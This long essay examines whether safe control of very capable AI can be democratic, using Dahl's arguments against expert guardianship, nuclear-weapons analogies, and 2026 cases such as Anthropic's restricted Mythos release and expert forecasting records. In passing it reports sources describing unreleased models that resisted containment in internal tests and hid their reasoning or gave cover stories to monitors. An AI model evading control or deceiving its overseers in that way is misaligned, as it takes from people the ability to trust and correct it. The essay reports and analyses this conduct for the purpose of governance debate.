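# Can very powerful AI be controlled safely under democratic government?

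## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Democratic control of artificial intelligence means the public's power to decide, through elections, organised groups or direct participation, what AI systems developers may build and how people may use them. People disagree about whether that power can survive the arrival of very capable AI. The incompatibility claim is that reliable control of such systems requires fast, secret, centralised decisions left to experts, and that such decisions cannot be democratic. The argument has a precedent in the debate over nuclear weapons. In 1953 the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy (quoted in the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

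### One release decision

On April 7, 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems first. Access has widened since, but according to the product page for Anthropic's *Claude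 Mythos 5.2*, that later version is still available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

An essay in Just Security, an online forum on security law, welcomed the choice but found it alarming that a government had to rely on a company's goodwill instead of the law. *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, in Tech Policy Press, objected that people who assess AI's risks for the public were not included.

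Part of the decision was technical and depended on how capable the model was and how quickly maintainers could patch the flaws it found. But someone also had to judge how much risk to accept for the sake of the model's benefits and whose systems deserved protection first, and engineers have no special standing to decide those questions. A public debate with all the relevant information would have given attackers a list of unrepaired flaws. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal nothing about the details but let outsiders check later that they match what the company had in April. It promised to release the details once a fix was in place.

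### Terms from AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes over time, so anyone who writes a rule for frontier models needs a way to update it.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. A company that sells access over the internet can cut off a customer, but it cannot take back copied weights.

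Internal use means a developer runs a model for its own purposes, such as research or writing code, without offering it to outsiders. A rule that applies only at public release does not cover internal use.

As of December 2026, the public cannot use the strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reports that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers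 testing other unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The models do not yet surpass people in virtually every field. Some people at the companies and in the wider research community have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### What counts as democratic control

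The incompatibility claim cannot be tested until "democratic" is defined. Sterre van Buuren's 2025 article *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* offers a suitable definition, since she framed it to ask much the same question about nuclear weapons. She defines democracy procedurally, by whether citizens control decisions, whatever ends they pursue. Citizens can exercise this control in three modes, at least one of which must give them meaningful power.

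In the representative mode, citizens choose officials, judge them and can remove them. Voters need distinct candidates and enough information to tell them apart, and officials must answer for what they do between elections. For Mythos, a legislature would have set rules on its release, and voters would have been able to punish legislators for bad rules.

In the pluralist mode, organisations outside the state, such as labour unions, press their members' interests through consultation, lobbying or protest. Van Buuren adds the condition that a group's power should be somewhat proportional to the share of the population it represents. Early access for a few dozen software companies and foundations does not meet that condition, even if their repairs are useful.

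In the participatory mode, citizens take part in the decision themselves, by referendum or in an assembly. For example, a panel chosen by lot could have considered how much risk of cyberattack to accept in exchange for wider access to the model.

All of this rests on political freedom, political equality and access to information. Van Buuren's definition also places some limits on outcomes. She holds that a democratic policy must not undermine those conditions, and that the state must ensure its citizens can go on governing. If a legislature freely voted for a reckless AI release that ended self-government, it would have failed by democratic standards as well as safety standards.

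Robert Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, gives a finer instrument, five criteria that an association must meet if its members are to govern it as equals:

- Effective participation: before the members adopt a policy, all of them have equal and effective opportunities to make their views known.
- Voting equality: every member has an equal and effective opportunity to vote, and all votes count the same.
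- Enlightened understanding: within reasonable limits of time, every member can learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences.
- Control of the agenda: the members alone decide what comes up for decision, and they can always reopen it.
- Inclusion: all, or at any rate most, adult permanent residents have these rights.

Control of the agenda is the easiest of these to overlook. Dahl imagines an association in which everyone may speak and vote, but only on proposals from a committee of the largest property owners. The committee never loses, even though the votes are fair. A public vote on whether to release a model would have a similar defect if its developer had already decided on its own to train the model and use it internally.

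Dahl concedes that no state has ever fully met these criteria and that none is likely to. They measure how close a state comes to an ideal, so an arrangement for controlling AI is not undemocratic merely because it falls short of them. It is fairer to compare the arrangement with how existing democracies handle other dangerous and technical matters.

### Delegation and guardianship

Dahl still thinks modern government could not function well without experts, though he believes they should serve it rather than rule. He accepts that governments, like individuals, must sometimes delegate important decisions. For example, a physician may know far better than her patient what the illness is and how to treat it. The patient can sensibly follow her advice and still keep the power to decide whether to undergo the treatment.

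The rival idea is guardianship, which Dahl traces to Plato, where a qualified minority rules because it knows best. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture on nuclear weapons, Dahl (1985) argued that delegation differs from guardianship because the public can take its authority back. Under guardians, people have given up that authority permanently, and their only recourse is revolution. Officials may also abuse delegated authority, which he called a serious but separate problem.

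A formal right to take authority back may be worth little, though. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes a passage from Dahl's 1985 book on the same subject, in which he supposes that most citizens know too little even to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate authority. In that case, they have lost control in practice, and the outward forms of democracy hide "a de facto regime of guardianship". The public is more likely to lose control of AI this way, because it requires no coup or change in the law. Van Buuren judges delegation by whether it stays responsive to the public and whether the public can hold the delegates to account. She therefore counts the sealed launch orders aboard British submarines as undemocratic, even though an elected prime minister writes them.

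Anthropic's decision about Mythos was a private decision with public consequences, in an area that lawmakers had left open. Neither delegation nor guardianship describes it well. The public had never lent the company authority to choose who could defend themselves first, as delegation requires, and a legislature could still take that choice away by statute, which guardianship rules out.

### The claim as an argument

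As a set of premises, the incompatibility claim looks like this:

1. Reliable control of very capable AI requires decisions that are fast, secret, centralised and left to experts.
2. Decisions of that kind remove at least one condition that democratic control needs.
3. Neither consent beforehand nor accountability afterwards repairs the loss.

It follows that safe control of very powerful AI cannot be democratic.

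The opening premise combines four requirements that need separate evidence. Tom Davidson argues for one of them, speed, in the European Center for Populism Studies' interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. He doubts that deliberation, elections and legal procedure can keep working when crises and breakthroughs unfold at machine speed. If he is right, that is a reason to make some decisions quickly, but not to make them secretly. In the Mythos case, there was reason to keep unpatched flaws secret but no need to rush the decision about release, because withholding the model gave people more time.

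The requirements also damage democracy in different ways. Speed prevents participation, because nobody can consult a union or convene an assembly in minutes. Secrecy deprives voters of the understanding they need to judge their representatives. Having a single body make every decision gives outside groups fewer places to apply pressure, and giving experts the final say lets them control the agenda. Some people would also require preventing dangerous AI everywhere in the world, which is hard to reconcile with inclusion because it binds people in countries that had no vote on the rules.

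The argument depends mostly on the premise about repair. Democracies already act quickly and secretly in some fields, under laws passed in advance and with accountability afterwards. A legislature could, for instance, set in advance the level of hacking ability at which a developer must withhold a model, and require the full record to be published once the flaws are fixed. Anthropic's hashes are a small working example of this later accountability, though the company offered them voluntarily. Defending the premise would require showing both that events will be too novel for rules written in advance and that the harm would be too fast or too severe for anyone to answer for it afterwards.

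The conclusion has three versions, which differ in strength, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. The strongest is that no democratic arrangement is safe, so a single safe one would refute it. Mills reports that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. If no arrangement of any kind is safe, the strongest version is true, but not because of democracy.

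A weaker version of the claim is only that democratic arrangements are less safe than the alternatives. This is a matter of degree, and it might be true of emergency shutdowns but false of inspections. Even if it were true, it would not settle what to do, because people would still have to decide how much safety to give up for self-government. Dahl argues that scientific knowledge is never enough to decide such trade-offs between ends.

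The remaining version of the claim is a prediction that democracies will drop their democratic arrangements under pressure, whether or not that makes anyone safer. Van Buuren, following the political scientist Daniel Deudney, expects the pressure to grow with the number and gravity of outside threats. She adds that governments tend to go too far because, when nobody can tell how much speed or secrecy is enough and the feared loss is enormous, they have an incentive to assume they need more. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened an effort by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to "a secret regulatory regime". This case supports the prediction but does not show that the secrecy was necessary.

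### Inherent and strategic limits

Van Buuren's most useful distinction is between two sources of lost control, inherent limits and strategic limits. An inherent limit comes from the technology itself, whatever policy a government chooses. A strategic limit comes from an assumption about what safety or strategy requires, so a government could avoid it by dropping the assumption.

Nuclear deterrence offers an example of each. On most accounts of deterrence, leaders must profess a willingness to use the weapons whether or not they have it, so voters who want the threat but not the use cannot tell which candidate agrees with them. This is a strategic limit, because a government could instead rely on the existence of its arsenal to deter attackers and let the public debate its intentions openly. But nuclear war between two armed states would probably wreck the courts, legislatures and electorates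 that might hold anyone responsible for it, and no change of doctrine would alter that. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy but that nuclear policy could become much more democratic.

A government that drops the assumption behind a strategic limit may end up less safe. But if a limit is called strategic, those who want to keep it have to name the specific threat it guards against and show how it helps. Inherent limits bind only a society that has the technology, and Van Buuren notes that disarmament would remove them altogether. The equivalent for AI is to stop building it, which Mills reports some insiders want companies to do.

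The cryptography findings show how the test applies to AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the two companies will not publish their methods, and the joint statement says they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. Withholding the methods has a factual basis, because publishing them could help attackers against any system that still relies on the weak mathematics. That basis shrinks as organisations move to newer standards, which both companies plan to do by mid-2027. Secrecy about who decides what to withhold, and under what legal authority, would have no such basis and would be strategic at best.

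Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, proposes something closer to an inherent limit. He argues that as the gap in ability between an AI system and its overseers widens, the system's opacity changes in kind, and the strongest forms defeat the disclosure that oversight normally relies on. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or give a cover story to the people monitoring them, which may be an early sign of this. If a model can mislead everyone who examines it, publishing its records gives both voters and expert committees little to judge by. Such opacity counts against human control in general, and it becomes an argument against democracy only if some smaller group can see what the public cannot.

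## Dahl's case against expert guardians

A small group's ability to see what the public cannot does not by itself justify letting that group decide. Robert Dahl worked through this problem for nuclear weapons, and he began as a pessimist about democracy. He wrote *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (Dahl, 1953) amid reports that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb. He observed that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably affected more lives than any old-fashioned authoritarian ruler ever had. But he did not blame secrecy alone. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk reprints, he writes that, "secrecy or no", atomic energy seemed to present choices beyond wide popular understanding and control. If he was right, publishing the secret files would not have been enough to give the public control over those choices.

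Dahl allowed that this might be a healthy democracy temporarily adjusting to something new. He also noted that fairly few people decide most policy in the countries the West calls democratic, so atomic energy was an extreme case of a familiar condition. Still, he counted it among a growing class of problems for which traditional theories of democracy had "no rational answer".

Dahl returned to the subject in a 1985 book, *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, and in a lecture based on it that he gave that March in Chile, then under military rule. Without retracting what he had said in 1953, he argued that rule by guardians would be worse than democracy even in the field where democracy worked worst.

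### The case for guardians

Advocates of guardianship, as Dahl presents them in *On Democracy*, can accept that everyone's interests count equally. They claim only that some people know better than most how to serve those interests, and they can hold this view without defending dictators. Dahl traces the idea from Plato and Confucius to Lenin's doctrine of a vanguard party. He admits that corrupt and brutal regimes have often used it as an excuse, but he says democratic ideas would also look poor if people judged them by their abuses.

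Much of the argument's appeal comes from ordinary life. Passengers do not vote on how to land the plane, parents decide for young children, and adults regret many of their own choices. Even the philosopher David Estlund, who defends democracy, asks in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) what could be "stupider than holding a vote" on a life-and-death medical decision.

The case for guardianship is strongest in nuclear strategy, because few policies are as complex and none could harm more people. The scientists, officers and officials who manage the weapons have spent their careers on the subject. A defender of guardianship need only claim that these experts are good enough by human standards, and a state that found them inadequate could train better ones. The defender could even use Dahl's worry about de facto guardianship to argue that an acknowledged guardianship,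 with careful selection and training, might be safer than an accidental one.

The argument for rule by expert guardians requires them to have moral competence (knowing which ends are worth pursuing), instrumental knowledge (knowing which policies will achieve those ends), and virtue (the will to seek the public good ahead of their own). Guardians who lacked any of these would be dangerous, so Dahl needs to show only that they would fall short on one, though he challenges all three.

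### Moral competence

Every nuclear strategy implies answers to moral questions, even if the strategists never discuss them. Dahl took many of his examples from a 1983 pastoral letter by the U.S. Catholic bishops on the moral problems of nuclear war.

A state that relies on deterrence makes its enemy believe it would fight a war that almost everyone thinks would be wrong. The bishops held that nobody could justify starting a nuclear war, even a limited one. They were much less definite about how much risk of war a state may run to prevent one. Some opponents of deterrence say that no risk is acceptable and would give up the weapons unilaterally. Supporters reply that unilateral disarmament would be unstable and would almost certainly end in Soviet domination.

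Deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first in a war requires both a factual estimate of how likely a limited strike is to grow into an all-out exchange and a moral judgement about whether that exchange could be justified. Someone who thinks a limited strike would probably lead to an all-out exchange, and that such an exchange is unjustifiable, has to rule out first use.

Dahl also thinks the distinction strategists draw between strikes on military forces and strikes on cities is highly artificial. In war games that the German defence ministry ran in 1962, the planners chose only military targets, yet the simulated deaths came to between 10 and 15 million. Dahl asks whether surrender could ever be better than starting or continuing such a war. A social scientist at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, ran into a taboo on this subject when he tried to study how wars end.

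Dahl sees no reason to think the few people who make nuclear policy have any special ability to answer such questions. Their expertise is of a different kind, and it may even dull their moral sense. He quotes Paul Bracken, an expert on nuclear command, who thought strategic debate did little more than make deterrence look logical so that its daily work could go on.

All this is good evidence that technical skill does not bring moral skill. But a defender of guardianship can reply that some people may still be better than others at moral judgement. Shaveko (2024) criticises Dahl's arguments in *The democracy and substantive justice* and concludes that governing needs virtues and competences that some people inevitably have more of. Dahl can grant this inequality. As Schaefer (1986) explains in *Review of Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl rejects the assumption that people with better information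 also choose better between values. That assumption treats citizens as "political children" and the decision-makers as their parents.

### Instrumental knowledge

The experts' claim is much stronger on matters of fact. Dahl accepts that some judgements require specialised knowledge that most people can't reasonably be expected to have. But he argues that this knowledge is narrower and less certain than guardianship requires. People who become experts in one field remain ignorant of others. He suggests testing anyone who claims a master science of policy by asking them to explain what they would do in a dozen different fields and having specialists in each field examine the answers.

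Experts also rely on assumptions that no science has established. Dahl's example is Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong probably will. Experience supports it about as well as it supports many generalisations in social science. A planner who ignores it can reach a different conclusion from a citizen who believes it, even if both have the same data.

Dahl's main example is the American decision to adopt MIRV, a technology that puts several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. It multiplied what each launcher could destroy. The Soviet Union then did the same, and arms control became harder. By the time Dahl wrote, the Pentagon itself was suggesting that both sides go back to smaller missiles with a single warhead, which would make verification easier. Many critics had predicted these problems at the time, and according to Dahl they relied on common sense about how the world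 works.

Dahl also gives smaller examples. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply. A former official who was responsible for the "Football", the case containing the coded messages for a nuclear launch, wrote that no president he served could open it. Only aides, junior officers and the head of the White House Military Office had the combination. Dahl also cites J. Scott Armstrong's 1980 review of research on forecasting, which found that expertise brought little benefit in a wide range of fields.

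The missile decision is a good argument against leaving experts alone, because people outside the deciding circle had the right answer. It is a weaker argument for trusting the public, because Dahl chose the case with hindsight and does not say how many of the critics were specialists or what most voters would have wanted. The missing power supply is also a weak argument for trusting the public, since better engineers would presumably have caught it. These failures still support outside criticism of experts, which guardians would have no duty to hear. Armstrong's finding applies only to predictions, and someone who predicts wars badly may still know exactly how a warhead works. This difference between understanding a system's parts and predicting what it will do also matters for AI experts.

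### Choosing between risks

Dahl thought research on decision-making had exposed a fatal flaw in guardianship that older philosophers could not have seen. In practice, most policies have only probable results, and choosing between them requires deciding how much risk to accept. Defenders of guardianship had often assumed that knowledge of the public good could be close to certain.

Dahl borrowed an experiment from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Respondents choose between two programmes to fight an unusual flu that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each saves 200 people on average, and most respondents choose the certain option. But when the researchers describe the same programmes by how many people die, as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds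 chance of 600, most choose the gamble. Kahneman and Tversky found the reversal as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones.

Sophistication did not protect people from the effects of a change in wording, but the general public is also prone to bias. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 participants in the United States, in which psychological biases raised support for nuclear strikes, particularly among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American troop deaths rose. On this evidence, ordinary people are at best as good as experts at judging risk. That is enough for Dahl's argument, because guardianship requires experts who are clearly better.

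He then poses a nuclear version, a choice between two strategies. The first offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill virtually everyone in the United States. The second makes war a good deal more likely, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl gives no probabilities, so the ones below are illustrative.

| | Chance of war | Share of population killed if war comes | Expected deaths, as a share of the population |
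|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Strategy B | 4% | 25% | 1% |

In a country of 300 million people, each strategy has an expected toll of 3 million deaths. A forecaster could confirm every number in the table and still have no reason to prefer either strategy. Someone who most wants to avoid any nuclear war will choose A, where war is a quarter as likely, while a person more concerned with the country's survival will choose B, because three-quarters of the people would survive even its worst outcome.

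The choice depends on how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose a quarter. If it is *k* times as bad, and the loss of a quarter counts as 1, the expected loss is 0.01*k* under A and 0.04 under B, so B is better whenever *k* is greater than 4. If only the number of lives matters, *k* is exactly 4. A person who also cares about future generations, or about whether anyone is left to rebuild, will set *k* higher, but expertise in missiles does not help determine its value.

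Dahl goes too far, though, when he says that the experts' greater competence disappears in such cases, because their estimates determine the threshold for *k*. If they found that the chance of war under B was 10%, *k* would have to be above 10 for B to be the better choice, and a voter who had favoured B might well switch. Experts can usually give only a vague range for each probability, which makes the threshold less precise, but their estimates are still useful. The example therefore supports a division of labour in which experts estimate the probabilities and people with political standing decide what the outcomes are worth.

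### Virtue

A group that had both kinds of knowledge would still have to use its power for other people's benefit. Dahl relies here on Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, and on John Stuart Mill's view that people are safe from harm by others only so far as they can protect themselves. He admits that these are rules of prudence, not scientific laws.

Dahl's evidence is the record of authoritarian regimes that called themselves the true guardians of the common good. Power corrupted their rulers, as Acton had warned, and it led the people who informed them to distort what they reported. No regime found a satisfactory way to choose and train guardians, or to remove bad ones from the top. The distorted information is the most troubling problem for anyone who hopes for well-meaning experts, because even a guardian with perfect motives would be working from false reports.

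*On Democracy* also asks who would choose the first guardians, whether they would then choose their own successors, like the members of a club, and who would dismiss an abusive one. If the public chose and dismissed the guardians, they would hold delegated authority and would no longer be guardians.

Dahl's evidence comes from whole governments, which had armies and police. A body of experts with authority over only one technology would have fewer ways to abuse its power, and courts could still restrain its members. The historical record is therefore weaker evidence against a technical regulator than against a ruling party. For AI, this difference is less reassuring the more power the technology would give whoever controlled it.

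### Worst cases and ideal cases

Dahl ends by comparing democracy and guardianship at their worst and at their best. A cautious person might choose the system whose worst possible outcome is less bad, a rule called minimax. Dahl thinks democracy wins easily by that rule. He says that an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people but an imperfect authoritarian regime is an abomination, and that undemocratic leaders made the worst blunders of the twentieth century. Democracies make mistakes too, but he regards each mistake as a chance to learn.

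Nuclear weapons weaken this argument, because people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Van Buuren points out that nuclear war is so fast, and so few people are involved in starting one, that there is no chance to reverse a launch decision. If a democracy's worst mistake and a guardian's worst mistake would both kill everyone, minimax favors neither.

Dahl's defenders could instead compare the next-worst outcome, which is probably permanent tyranny. Guardianship is closer to it, so democracy would be the better choice on that comparison. But minimax ignores probability, and few people would want to do that when extinction is possible. If democracy doubled the chance of extinction from 1% to 2%, the minimax choice would stay the same. The worst-case argument therefore fails on its own for irreversible disasters, and Dahl also needs to claim that guardians would be no less likely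 to cause one. The missile decision and the record of distorted information give that claim some support, but they are weak evidence about a technology that has not yet caused a disaster of that size.

A public that permanently hands its authority to experts also cannot easily undo that decision, and it would discover any mistake too late. Many technical decisions can be reversed in only one direction. A developer can restart a halted AI project, but nobody can recall model weights that others have copied. A legislature worried about irreversible mistakes could therefore let experts stop a project but not authorize one.

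Dahl also makes a simpler argument, which compares the two systems in their ideal forms. In a perfect guardianship only the guardians would be free to take part in making the laws they live under, while in a perfect democracy everyone would. Taking part also develops people's capacity for moral judgement, which he thinks guardianship would blunt. The argument works if the two ideals are otherwise equally good. A defender of guardians could answer that perfect guardians would by definition make the safest choices, and that a better chance of survival matters more than a share in lawmaking. Dahl could reply that a perfect democracy would have well-informed citizens and excellent advisers, so it need not choose any worse. That seems right, but it doesn't help much in choosing between governments with fallible officials and distracted voters.

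### Knowledge and the right to rule

The philosopher Jason Brennan starts with the problem of distracted voters. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines three juries. One ignores the trial, another convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and the third convicts a man for being a Muslim. The defendants have no duty to accept these verdicts, even if the verdicts happen to be correct and even if the same jurors judged every other case well. Brennan concludes that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision.

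The principle applies to elections because voters choose the people who will make such decisions for everyone. Voters have little incentive to study the issues, since a single vote almost never changes the result. Brennan would restrict the vote to citizens who can show enough competence, perhaps by passing an exam.

This is much milder than guardianship. Elections continue, and Brennan claims only that a restricted electorate would be less unjust than a universal one. He also avoids the problem of finding people who are fit to rule, since he asks only to exclude those who are not. But his principle covers officials as well as voters, and it applies to each decision separately. If competence includes consistent judgement about risk, Kahneman and Tversky's sophisticated respondents fail too. An exam in basic social science would not identify who can say how much worse it is to lose a whole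 country than a quarter of it. For nuclear policy, the principle rules out careless decisions but does not settle who should decide.

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which decisions those are, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. His reply to the expert is "what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund requires one that every reasonable point of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), he adds that educated people may share biases of race or class, which could cancel out the benefit of their education.

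Knowledge still matters in Estlund's account, because a coin toss treats everyone fairly but could not justify the force of law. He compares democracy to a jury trial, where even a wrong verdict is binding because trials tend to do better than chance. He accepts that a democracy of mostly selfish, uninformed voters would lack this authority. His defence of democracy therefore depends on the public being able to understand something of the issue, and in 1953 Dahl doubted that it could in the case of atomic energy.

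Brennan concedes that an exam might well fail Estlund's test of acceptability, but he thinks rule by the incompetent is the greater injustice. Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's argument would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system. *Estlund on Epistocracy* makes the narrower objection that Estlund's argument does not rule out every form of rule by the knowledgeable.

*Authority and Expertise* offers a more practical argument against expert rule. Following an expert helps a person only if it is easier to work out what the expert's directives require than to judge the matter unaided. In a society with deep disagreements, many citizens will not find it easier, and the rest will have reason to follow different experts, so no expert has authority over everyone. The argument is stronger where experts disagree among themselves.

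The political scientist Hélène Landemore challenges the assumption that a few experts judge better. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), she argues that the quality of democratic decisions depends more on how differently the participants think than on how able each one is. Similar experts are likely to get stuck at the same point, and someone who approaches the problem differently may get them past it. A review of this line of work in La Vie des idées traces the idea to Aristotle. Estlund illustrates Aristotle's point with a test on which the best performer working alone would do worse than a team of the top several, even though adding people lowers the average ability.

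Landemore concludes that a democratic procedure is likely to decide better than a council of experts or a benevolent dictator. According to *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (2016), her argument rests heavily on studies of collective intelligence by Lu Hong and Scott Page. It is uncertain how well these results apply to nuclear weapons or AI, since a new idea helps only if the group can recognise that it is better. The missile decision does fit her theory, because outside critics saw what the planners missed.

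Estlund points out, however, that good discussion does not require equal votes, since a small elite could listen to everyone's arguments and then vote alone. Landemore's case therefore only gives guardians a reason to consult widely. Dahl's argument about virtue explains why everyone should have a vote, because rulers who can ignore advice without penalty may well do so when it is unwelcome.

### What the public would need to know

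Rejecting guardians does not solve the problem Dahl described in 1953. In *On Democracy* he writes that supporters of democracy would be foolish to ignore the question of how to rely on experts while keeping political equality, but says he will have to ignore it there. The 1985 book went further. Schaefer reports that Dahl saw the public's poor information as the central problem and believed modern technology could spread accessible information to everyone. Dahl also proposed panels of citizens chosen by lot. Foreign Policy In Focus dismissed his proposals as "so much tweaking" and called for abolishing nuclear weapons instead.

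Dahl's remedy suits one part of the choice between strategies A and B. Without learning any physics, people can decide how much worse it would be to lose everyone than to lose a quarter. But they would also need estimates of the odds from experts they had reason to trust, and better information for the public does not guarantee that such experts exist.

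## Whether AI experts know enough to decide alone

Dahl's division of labour between experts and the public works only if experts can estimate the odds, and it is far from certain that they can do so for AI. The two jobs are also harder to separate in practice than in an example with invented probabilities.

### The parts of a safety decision

Anyone deciding whether to release a model has to judge what it can do, how likely it is to cause serious harm, how much risk is acceptable, and who will bear that risk.

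Experts inside the companies write mostly about what their models can do and how likely harm is. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues at length that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) would do little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably limit any catastrophe. These are technical claims that evidence could disprove. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had raised the rating from "very low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

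No test can show whether a low risk is low enough. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause a disaster that kills a million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. It also speeds up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year. Someone who simply counts lives would release it, but someone who thinks nobody may impose a risk of mass death on people who have not agreed to it would refuse. A third person might object that the patients live in rich countries and the likely victims in poor ones. Better testing could correct the 1 in 10,000 estimate, but the three might still disagree.

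Value judgements also enter the technical half of the work. Somebody has to choose which harms to count and what baseline to measure risk against. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threat models. Anthropic estimated both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, which is the risk they add given that other companies' models exist. If every company looked only at marginal risk, each could find its own contribution small while the total kept growing.

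Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk from AI depends on choices by the people who build it and the societies that govern it. An expert can estimate the risk with a given set of safeguards, but how much to spend on safeguards is a separate decision.

Two of Anthropic's own decisions depended on more than engineering. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it did so partly because it thought unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release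 of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Either decision may have been sensible, but both required judgments about competitors and acceptable danger that knowledge of neural networks does not supply.

### The record of expert forecasts

Experts have a stronger claim to decide matters of fact, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that events have since settled. Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four of the settled questions about it.

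| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Unlikely things sometimes happen, and the four results are not independent, since a general speed-up in AI would affect them all. The forecasters expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about technology in general. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, partly because many questions were about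 quantities that change slowly or rare events that did not occur.

A more serious problem for expert rule is that people who expected long-term catastrophe were about as accurate on these questions as people who dismissed it. A government could not tell which experts to trust about extinction by checking who had been right so far.

A larger and newer panel also disagreed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts made up about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. In the panel's second survey, which 277 experts answered in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann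 hypothesis, one of those problems, came about fourteen months later, in November 2026. The median expert had correctly thought such a result more likely than not, but a 60% chance spread evenly over the years to 2040 is about 4% a year, or roughly 5% for those fourteen months.

By spring 2026 the panel had raised its expectations. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert sees an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this roughly as AI that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. If it arrives, the median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The panel's answers leave both of these dates open, and a law suited to 2039 would look quite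 different from one suited to 2065. The experts were also more hopeful than the people they would be deciding for, with 57.5% expecting AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

### Agreement about safety research

Forecasts of AI progress can eventually be checked against what happens, but much safety work has no such answer, so the only available check is whether qualified people agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured such agreement on one task, judging which of two research proposals is better.

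Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, and had an AI model write 135 proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The team tested a researcher's preference between two proposals by comparing it with the preferences of the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

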